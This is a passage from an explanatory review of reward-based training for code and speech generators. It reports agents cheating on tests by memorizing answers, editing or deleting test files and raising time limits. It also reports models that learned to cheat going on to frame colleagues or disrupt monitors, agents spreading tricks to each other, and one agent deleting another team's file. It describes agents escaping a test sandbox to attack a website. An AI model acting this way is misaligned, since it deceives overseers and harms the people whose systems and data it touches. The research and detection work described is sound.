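| Imitating the secure versions | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the imitation part | 8.0% | 27.4% |

The two columns come from different benchmarks. Imitation accounts for nearly all the gain in correctness and slightly more than half the gain in security, and LPO adds the rest. The last row has the fewest security problems but also the worst programs. Without the imitation part, models drifted towards code that doesn't parse, which an analyser can count as secure. The full method can also reduce correctness. With another model, Mistral-7B, imitation raised the share of solved problems from 27.4% to 37.1%, and LPO then lowered it to 28.7%.

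In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two earlier methods with their own, SecCoderX, on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and found that the earlier methods lost more functionality. The last column scores each secure program by how well it works and gives insecure programs zero.

| Method | Secure | Works | Secure and works |
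| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No security training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder (imitation) | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec (preference pairs) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX uses GRPO with a reward model that checks each program for a particular type of vulnerability. Since an empty program would always count as secure, the reward also favours programs that stay close in length and structure to what the original model wrote. This is a bit like a KL penalty, but it applies to the code itself instead of its probability.

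These gains are modest. The figures average two benchmarks. One checks programs with real unit tests, and there the last column rose only from 32.9% to 34.3%. On the other, a language model judged whether the code worked. On four detection benchmarks, an average of about 41% of the programs the reward model flagged were fine.

The choice of measurement can matter more than the training method. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested several security-trained models with multiple analysers and with functional tests. One analyser rated 54.6% of SafeCoder's output secure, but only 10.2% passed all the analysers and also worked. Between 37% and 60% of the models' output didn't work at all, and the analysers were especially likely to rate such code secure. In contrast, *DeepGuard* (2026), which hardens models without preference training, reports that 80.8% of one small model's programs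 were both secure and correct on its benchmark. Such figures can rank methods on the same test, but they don't measure how secure AI-written code is in general.

Insecure code can also enter the training data because it passed the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined agents' solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding model. Of 873 solutions, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution on a case described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, but a language model judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. One of these removed a login system's requirement for an encrypted connection. No person checked the verdicts, and two further reviews by language models put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%.

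Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a change in an open-source project may be too strict, because their author wrote them for that change and not for every valid solution. Rajan reports that an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench tasks found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Code that someone has to maintain

Other programmers will have to read and change most code later. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't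 fix the reported problem.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had merged all of them at the time. The estimate of about half already adjusts for this strictness. METR notes that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could have done.

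Training for maintainability is harder than training for correctness. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) treats correctness, security and the absence of "code smells" (signs of poor design) as preferences with a checkable best answer, but not speed, simplicity or brevity. Developers can still count lines or branches, and Zhong and colleagues suggest using their 30 automatic checks as rewards. But a model rewarded for using fewer lines could learn to squeeze everything into a few unreadable ones.

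Extra instructions can also make code less correct. When Zhong and colleagues gave models five extra instructions that had nothing to do with what the code should compute, the average share of tasks solved fell by about 6%. Even the best model followed all five in fewer than half of the tasks when it got them all at once.

### What the programmer meant

A helpful code generator writes what the programmer intended, which usually goes beyond what they specified. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A function that calls itself instead gives the right numbers and passes the tests, but the user explicitly asked for a loop. In the web shop, the programmer didn't mention injection, but they would still not want any visitor to be able to read every order.

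A model can go too far in guessing what a programmer wants. A programmer who asks for a small bug fix may not want the model to redesign three neighbouring files, even if the new design is better. If the request is ambiguous and a wrong guess would cause serious problems, the model can ask. But ordinary unit tests check only the code the model finally submits, so it gets no credit for asking a good question.

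What users prefer can also differ from what is good for them or for others. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) gave coding assistants stored notes saying that the user prefers certain insecure practices. In most settings, the assistants' programs then passed more tests. If the programmer at the web shop preferred such practices, version A would match that preference and pass the tests, but it would expose the orders of customers who never agreed to that. These customers are third parties, like the people in the pictures that Grok altered.

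### Faulty code, malicious code and destructive commands

Faulty code harms people, and the programmer, the company and the customers would all prefer a version without the fault. Because they agree, better tests, analysers and preference data can help. The main obstacle is that the fault may stay hidden for months after someone accepts the code.

Malicious code on request is almost the reverse problem, because the code does more harm the better it works. A program that encrypts a victim's files and demands a ransom could pass every test, and the user who asked for it would rate it highly. Training for correctness therefore makes this problem worse, and the model has to refuse because of the program's purpose. That purpose can be hard to tell from the code. A tool that searches a network for weak points is useful to both the network's owner and an attacker. Preference data can also be used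 for either protection or harm. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that someone could use its insecure programs to train a model that writes vulnerable code on purpose.

An agent can also do damage with the commands it runs, even if the code it submits is flawless. A programmer can read a suggested function before running it, but an agent often runs a command before anyone has read it. For example, an agent fixing a bug might delete a folder that looks like old test data but contains the only copy of a customer database. The agent still receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass afterwards.

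During training, the sandbox keeps such mistakes from hurting anyone. But the folder never contains a real customer's data, so the model gets no penalty for deleting it unless developers add one. *What Broke & Why* recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, both to protect the sandbox and to stop the agent from sabotaging the tests. A filter can easily block a command that erases a whole disk, but whether a particular folder is safe to delete depends on its contents and whether anyone has a backup.

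## How do code generators cheat on tests, and does the cheating spread?

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and usually see some of the tests, so it has several ways to pass without solving the task. It can write a program that returns the expected outputs for the test inputs and nothing useful for any others. It can alter the tests or the software that runs them. It can also tailor the program's output to what the grader checks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an early case involving GenProg, an automatic programming system that was supposed to sort a list. The grader only checked that the output was in order, and GenProg's program returned an empty list, which always meets that condition.

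Agents sometimes find the answer somewhere they shouldn't have had access to, which the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination. On SWE-bench, for instance, agents have looked at later versions of a project that contained the fix.

These cheats all earn the same reward during training as an honest solution, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. The usual defence is to hide some of the tests from the agent.

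### What a held-out test catches

Suppose an agent has to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, and those divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The agent can see the tests for 2023 and 2024, but the developers hold back a test for 2028.

| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 (held out) | Actual fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the full rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |
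| Returns yes for 2024 and no for every other year | Pass | Pass | Fail | Misses all other leap years |
| Returns yes for every fourth year | Pass | Pass | Pass | Wrong for 2100 |
| Always returns yes, after the agent changed the expected answer for 2023 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Wrong for about three years in four |

The held-out test catches only the memorized answer. If the developers had held back 2100 instead, which isn't a leap year, they would have caught the last two programs but missed the memorized answer, because that program returns no for every year except 2024. Using both years would catch all three. But a real task can have unlimited possible inputs, so no set of tests can cover them all.

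Failing a held-out test doesn't prove that the agent cheated, either. A programmer who forgot about century years could write the every-fourth-year program in good faith.

### EvilGenie

EvilGenie measures how often agents cheat when cheating is easy. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, an agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a script for running the tests, and most of the tests with their answers. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They also checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and had language models read each finished program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

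They tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). These were the results for the 145 problems with sound tests:

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Memorized answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
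| Altered the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial shortcut | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Outright cheating was rare, but a fifth of Claude Code's programs contained a partial shortcut, typically computing small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because it may be the best the agent could manage.

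On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex memorized answers for four of them, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but it makes sense that agents cheat more when honest solutions fail.

None of the detection methods was perfect. The held-out tests caught fourteen programs that had passed every visible test, but four of these were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every test. On the 145 sound problems, the file check flagged only correct Gemini programs, usually because Gemini had deleted the test script after passing. It had probably learned in training to tidy up.

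The language-model judges did best. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the sound problems and had no known misses. But people reviewed few of the programs that no method had flagged, so a cheat that got past every method would probably not appear in these figures.

All three agents ran models that are now more than a year old. In a separate comparison, Anthropic's later reasoning models solved more of the problems and cheated less. Gabor and colleagues caution that these models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

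### Comparing attempts

Judges do much worse when the cheating is subtler and the record is longer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 rollouts, 268 of which contained at least one of 54 kinds of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rollouts as realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, with an average of 26 messages each, and three software engineers reviewed them. In one rollout, the user wants code to finish within a time limit, and the agent raises the limit instead of making the code faster.

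The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one rollout at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score gives equal weight to spotting cheats and recognizing honest work. Flipping a coin would score about 50% on an evenly mixed set, but a detector can score lower if it labels nearly everything honest. Every rollout Claude Opus 4.5 flagged contained a cheat, but the model missed many others that did too.

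Comparing attempts to find cheats fits well with GRPO, which already produces a group of attempts at each task. If nine attempts speed up the code and the tenth raises the time limit, the tenth stands out. However, the detectors were worse at identifying the type of cheat when more of the group was cheating. This is a problem because a successful cheat becomes more common during training until most of the group uses it. Detectors also tended to judge a cheat legitimate if the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

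*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use without a judge. For those loopholes, this is much more reliable than using a judge, but an agent could still find others.

### How exploitable are the training tasks?

Developers can also look for weak tests before training starts. Rajan, who also reviewed training data and found wrong solutions that had passed their tests, looked for weak tests in 49 SWE-bench tasks. For each task, Rajan asked a language model to write changes that passed the tests without fixing the reported bug. A task counted as hackable if a passing change behaved differently from the project's real fix on at least one input.

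With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the percentage depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and an environment that seems safe today may be hackable by next year's model.

"Hackable" is a broad label, though. With Sonnet 5.5, the difference showed up on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks. The attacker had also seen the beginning of the real fix, as an example of what not to write. Without that example, the hackable share fell to 32.0%, and 31% of the supposed exploits were the correct fix. An audit that only checked whether the attacker's change passed would have counted these correct fixes as cheating.

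Rajan's examples from real training data include a solution that detected the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the answers in a prewritten table. Training on such solutions can teach a model to cheat even if nobody asked it to. But it isn't clear how much harm weak tests do overall. Rajan makes no claim about this and cites a preregistered experiment on simple Python tasks, in which weak tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points.

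Repairing the tests is difficult too. When a language model wrote extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of them rejected the project's real fix. Developers can catch this by running each new test on the real fix first. Some newer benchmarks are still exploitable after extensive repairs. A single round of attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2.

### Current cheating rates

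The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, whereas Rajan's attacker was instructed to cheat. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

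| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little, because a model that always cheats in just one of the 25 scenarios gets 4%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

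As well as fooling a test, Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared folder deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. So these rates don't measure how often the models would fake a test result specifically. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

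All such counts include only the cheating that was detected. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to monitor agents in its own evaluations, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

### Does a model that cheats on code behave worse elsewhere?

Cheating can spread from one task to others, so better code tests may not be enough to solve the problem. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces 8,993 tasks for training and measuring reward hacking, and reports that training on minor cheating greatly increased cheating on other tasks.

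In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and Redwood Research, reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also started to behave badly in situations unrelated to code. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, describe the experiment and repeat it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

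The original experiment started with a pretrained model. In one version, the researchers continued its training on invented documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that described three ways to fool a grader. They then gave it some practice on coding transcripts and trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the three tricks worked. In the other version, they described the tricks in the prompt instead of in documents. Finally, they ran six tests of bad behaviour outside those tasks, including whether the model would disrupt a system that monitored it or frame a colleague.

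The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on these tests got worse. Training on the documents alone had no such effect, so MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the change to the cheating. When they told the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting, it still learned to cheat, but its other behaviour worsened much less. The idea is that a model which takes a permitted shortcut doesn't learn to break rules in general.

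Golechha and colleagues used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. With documents instead, only the Olmo models did. The table shows how often these models misbehaved after two separate training runs each:

| Model | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor |
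| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The model in the first row framed a colleague in 65% of attempts, which is alarming, but that one test accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points in its average. On the other five tests, it misbehaved 2.4% of the time on average. The misbehavior therefore did spread to some tests, but much less generally than "misaligned" suggests.

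The comparison with a control group also weakens the result. Golechha and colleagues gave other copies of the models the same reinforcement learning but closed the loopholes. Olmo 32B became significantly worse than its control, but the difference was less clear for Olmo 7B because its control had also drifted towards bad behaviour.

The test of inoculation prompting didn't clearly support the original finding. The researchers trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from forbidding the tricks to requesting them. The model learned to cheat with all six, but they report that bad behaviour on the colleague and monitor tests was highest with inoculation prompts. This isn't strong evidence against the method, because they tested only one small model and trained it with a KL penalty that may have reduced the spread anyway.

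The weaker results have several possible explanations. Golechha and colleagues didn't have Anthropic's models or know the details of its training. Their original scoring had also counted some confused or meaningless answers from small models as misaligned, after which they used a stricter judge that flagged only clearly malicious behaviour.

### Cheating from one agent to another

Agents that work together can also copy each other's tricks without further training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test's isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

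Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They used documents and reinforcement learning to teach small open models to cheat, then showed those models' passing solutions as examples to other agents working on different tasks. A result counted as a hack only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often the other agents cheated after seeing ten examples. The examples in one column mostly hid the trick in a settings file for the tests, and those in the other mostly ended the tests early.

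| Agent | Settings file | Early ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The settings-file trick probably spread more easily because a settings file looks like a normal part of a software project. Most of the weaker open models hardly copied either trick, perhaps because they couldn't recognize it or carry it out. That doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.5, which is strong at programming.

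Hu and colleagues also worked out when a trick grows or dies out as agents pass their solutions along. In simplified form, suppose a small share x of the shared solutions are hacks, each agent looks at k solutions, and an agent that sees one hack copies it with probability θ. About k · x of the agents see a hack, so about k · θ · x of them produce one. Only passing solutions move on. If a share u of the agents solve the task honestly, then

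next share of hacks ≈ (k · θ / u) · x

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the share of hacks falls by almost half each round if agents honestly solve 90% of the tasks. If they solve only 20%, it grows 2.5-fold each round. This helps explain why cheating persisted mainly on hard tasks in the experiments, in some cases long after the original cheating agent had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the agents also added increasingly persuasive justifications for the trick to the code.

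In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated without seeing an example. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. On a new problem with no examples, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

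Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed review, so removing rejected cheats from the shared record might work better than labelling them. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of hacks in the final output, but reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

### Did the researchers plant the result?

MacDiarmid, Golechha, Hu and their colleagues all told their models how to cheat before rewarding them for it, so one could object that they created the problem they found. In Hu and colleagues' study, that knowledge clearly mattered, since cheating hardly spread from agents that had received only the documents containing it or only the reinforcement learning.

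But agents also cheat without such preparation, as they did in EvilGenie and in Vaid's experiments. Golechha and colleagues add that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary training data, or may have already. The planted documents are therefore a reasonable stand-in for what a large model might learn from the internet, but Golechha and colleagues trained on nothing else at that stage, which gave the documents far more weight than they would normally have.

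The objection is stronger against the claim that cheating causes other bad behaviour, because the documents might cause that behaviour directly. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of their four models behave worse, contrary to the original result. One of these, GPT-OSS-120B, never learned to cheat from the documents, so cheating can't explain its change.

In the versions without documents, which avoid this problem, most of Golechha and colleagues' models still became more likely than the controls to disrupt the monitor or frame a colleague. However, the prompt told the models not to use the tricks, so the training rewarded disobedience as well as cheating. If disobedience is what carries over, telling models they may take the shortcut should reduce the other misbehavior, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

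## How is a speech generator trained, and what do its scores miss?

In many current speech generators, a tokenizer turns recorded speech into a sequence of tokens, each standing for a short stretch of sound, and a language model learns to predict the speech tokens for a given text. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system whose tokenizer has 59,049 possible tokens and uses 12.5 per second of speech. A flow-matching model then fills in acoustic detail, and a final network produces the sound wave.

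DPO and GRPO work on the language model just as they do for text, because the probability of a token sequence is easy to compute. The flow-matching part needs the same added randomness as an image generator. Finding a good score is harder than adapting these training methods.

### Three automatic scores

The closest thing speech has to a unit test is the word error rate. A speech recognizer transcribes the generated recording, and a program compares the transcript with the intended text:

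word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the text

If the text is "Your appointment is on Tuesday" and the transcript reads "Your appointment is Thursday", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. For languages such as Chinese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead.

Speaker similarity measures how closely a generated voice matches the intended speaker's. A speaker-verification network turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the score is the cosine similarity between the lists for the generated recording and a real recording of that speaker.

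The last common score is a predicted listener rating. People rate recordings from 1 to 5, and a network learns to predict the average rating. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used one such predictor, UTMOS, directly as the reward. UTMOS was trained on 14 hours of rated audio.

Some speech quality predictors are easy to fool. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained small networks to alter recordings slightly so that their predicted ratings rose. They counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. The attacks succeeded on 90% of recordings for the predictor NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS.

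These differences are large enough to matter when choosing a reward, but the percentages apply only to this rather mild attack. Alavi and Williamson cite earlier work in which a stronger attack badly degraded clean speech while UTMOS's rating stayed the same. They ran no listening test, so it's unclear how bad the altered recordings sounded. But they did find the usual pattern when they trained a noise-removal model on SSL-MOS. The predicted rating rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ, a standard measure of quality relative to a clean original, fell by 0.23.

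### Clear but flat

None of the three scores directly measures prosody, the melody, rhythm and stress of speech. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice with GRPO, using a reward that combined character error rate with a likelihood term. They then added speaker similarity to the reward. Separately, they trained the original model with three rounds of DPO, each on 200 new pairs of recordings that people had compared. Listeners judged which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow, and the researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess.

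| Training | Character error rate | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO gave the lowest error rate but also the lowest listener rating, and the speech became nearly monotone. The model trained with GRPO scored 396 points below the original model, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would prefer the original about nine times in ten.

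The error rate is the same for a lively reading and a dull one if the recognizer produces the same transcript. Expression can therefore only worsen the score, because a stretched vowel or a sudden drop in pitch may lead to a transcription error. Over 1.6 million training prompts, even a small advantage for careful, steady speech could add up. Adding a score for speaker similarity didn't help, since a monotone voice can still sound like the right person. This addition also made training unstable, and the model often failed to stop after finishing its text.

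The evidence for the DPO remedy is weaker. Round 2 leads the original model by 40 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the other two rounds did worse than the original. All the ratings come from 596 votes by 27 people, spread over nine systems. Training on the human preference pairs did avoid the collapse, but the experiment didn't test whether it could restore a voice that had already become flat.

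Developers can automatically reward some parts of prosody, such as which words a speaker stresses. The stressed word in "Your appointment is on Tuesday" can determine whether the sentence corrects the day or the person. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) used a network that detects stressed words. They rewarded correct stress, a low error rate and speaker similarity, and trained only the duration predictor, the part of the generator that chooses how long the recording should be. Listeners preferred the emphasis in its output to that in the test set's own synthetic recordings by 53.7% to 36.0%. They preferred it to the emphasis from the same generator with ordinary fine-tuning and no duration predictor by only 35.5% to 32.5%, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the reward.

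### Slow speech for older listeners

A learned reward for speaking style can also make a voice exaggerate that style. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a Cantonese voice that suits older people. Older adults tire quickly when comparing recordings, so the researchers had healthcare professionals record 125 texts twice, once as if speaking to an older person and once like a newsreader. A reward model learned to score the first style higher.

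The full reward was the harmonic mean of this style score and a pronunciation score, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Eight people aged 66 to 83 then rated how much they liked the results.

| Speech | Length | Silence | Rating (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals' recordings | 19.3 s | 5.4 s | 3.45 |
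| Imitation of the recordings | 19.6 s | 5.4 s | 3.55 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 27.6 s | 11.5 s | 2.70 |
| GRPO, updated reward model | 19.6 s | 5.4 s | 3.78 |

When trained with a fixed reward model, the generator doubled the silence and drew out the speech. In one example from Han and colleagues, the reward model scored a professional's recording at 2.67 and two drawn-out generated versions at 3.50 and 3.67. The professionals had spoken slowly and paused often, and the reward model's training data presumably included no bad examples that were too slow. The pronunciation score did little to catch the problem, because long pauses leave most words intelligible.

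To fix this, Han and colleagues added the generator's own recordings to the reward model's training data, ranked below the professionals' speech and above the neutral examples, and retrained it. They repeated this five times, which brought the rating back to 3.54, about the same as with imitation alone. A second stage with 5,000 more sentences raised it to 3.78.

With eight listeners and ten recordings per system, the damage from the fixed reward model is much clearer than the final gain over imitation. The listeners rated only how much they liked the speech. The project was motivated by older people's difficulty understanding speech, and they may not understand a voice better just because they like it.

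### Gates and weighted sums

Another way to protect intelligibility is to withhold the whole reward when it fails. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, did this for a model that performs dialogue in character. Their style score uses a pretrained audio model. They give it the generated line as context and measure how probable it then finds the actor's real recording of the same line. If the two styles match, the real recording should be easier to predict. The reward is

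0 if the character error rate is above 20%, otherwise style score + 15 − 10 · character error rate

A line with a style score of −4.7 and an error rate of 1% gets a reward of 10.2. At a 20% error rate the reward is 8.3, but at 21% it is zero. Up to 20%, each extra percentage point of errors lowers the reward by 0.1, as much as a 0.1 drop in the style score does. That weighting seems sensible, since listeners agreed with the style score more than 80% of the time when two recordings' style scores differed by more than 0.1.

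Listeners rated how well the speech fitted the character and scene:

| Training | Character error rate | Rating (0.5–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.3% | 3.18 |
| Style reward only | 61.1% | 1.15 |
| Error-rate reward only | 0.8% | 2.33 |
| Both | 1.1% | 3.58 |

When trained on only the style reward, the model added repetitive noises to the ends of its lines and got the best style score of all. When trained on only the error rate, its speech became flatter, as in Shin and colleagues' experiment. Combining the two clearly works better than using either alone, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of the ordinary penalty below it.

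Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS uses weighted sums instead, in two stages. The reward for its language model is

a · content + b · duration + c · diversity + d · prosody

The content term measures whether a recognizer can recover the text from the tokens. The duration term penalizes recordings of abnormal length, the diversity term discourages mechanical repetition, and the prosody term rewards plausible timing and pauses. These terms address the failures in the other experiments fairly directly. Xiang and colleagues also exclude extreme failures, such as recordings that never end, from the GRPO updates.

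Later, they train the flow-matching model on a weighted sum of speaker similarity, intelligibility and DNSMOS. They first divide each score by its standard deviation within the batch, so that no score dominates just because it varies more. Unlike a gate, a sum lets a very good voice match make up for a few unclear words.

Xiang and colleagues report that pushing the error rate lower consistently made speech less natural and expressive, so they stopped short of the lowest rate they could reach. Even so, on a standard Chinese test, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS had a character error rate of 0.84%, lower than the 1.26% for real recordings. Its high DNSMOS scores are weak evidence of quality, because it was trained on DNSMOS. Blind listening votes are better evidence, and in July 2026 the model ranked first on a public leaderboard of such votes, though its lead over the second system was within the margin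 of error. The researchers don't test the reward terms one by one, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

### Expert recordings as preferred examples

Developers could also avoid scores by using DPO with a good recording as the winner and the model's own attempt as the loser. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this with two generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. The winning recordings came either from real people or from a stronger generator, Qwen3-TTS.

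They compared four training objectives. DPO and WPO, a version that gives more weight to pairs the current model finds likely, depend only on the gap between winner and loser. APO-zero and NCA treat the two separately, so they directly encourage the model to make the winner more likely. These are the word error rates for CosyVoice after training on real recordings:

| Objective | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
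| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.77% |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.67% |

Before this training the rate was 3.87%, so DPO made the model worse even at the better setting. DPO reaches 95% confidence in the right order of a pair once the gap in log-probability has grown by about 29 at β = 0.1, or about 294 at β = 0.01. As in version B of the Diffusion-DPO example, the model widened the gap while getting worse at both recordings. At β = 0.01, a typical token of the expert speech became about 32 times less likely than before training.

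But a falling probability doesn't always mean worse speech. When Qwen3-TTS supplied the examples, DPO at β = 0.1 also made the expert speech less likely, yet CosyVoice's error rate fell from 3.87% to 3.27%. Similarly, DPO on real recordings raised GPT-SoVITS's error rate from 9.50% to 18.12%, while DPO on synthetic ones lowered it from 9.50% to 7.54%.

This may be partly because the generator learns from tokens rather than the original sound. When the researchers converted recordings into CosyVoice's tokens and back, the real ones largely lost their advantage in intelligibility, while the synthetic ones kept theirs. A good recording can therefore be a poor training example for a particular model, and even a suitable example can make the model worse if the training objective or settings are wrong. Vu and colleagues tried only two values of β and ran no listening test. They relied on NISQA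 to measure sound quality, the predictor that Alavi and Williamson found easiest to fool.

### Emotional manipulation and voice cloning

Developers also train speech generators to express emotions. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mandarin generator that learned from an emotion classifier's score and began to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which the classifier wrongly scored as emotion. Listeners rated its speech slightly higher for emotion than a fine-tuned model's (3.65 against 3.52) and slightly lower for naturalness (3.61 against 3.72), though both differences are within the margin of error. The researchers then made the classifier harder to fool by training it on mixed and slightly distorted examples. A generator trained with the improved classifier scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness.

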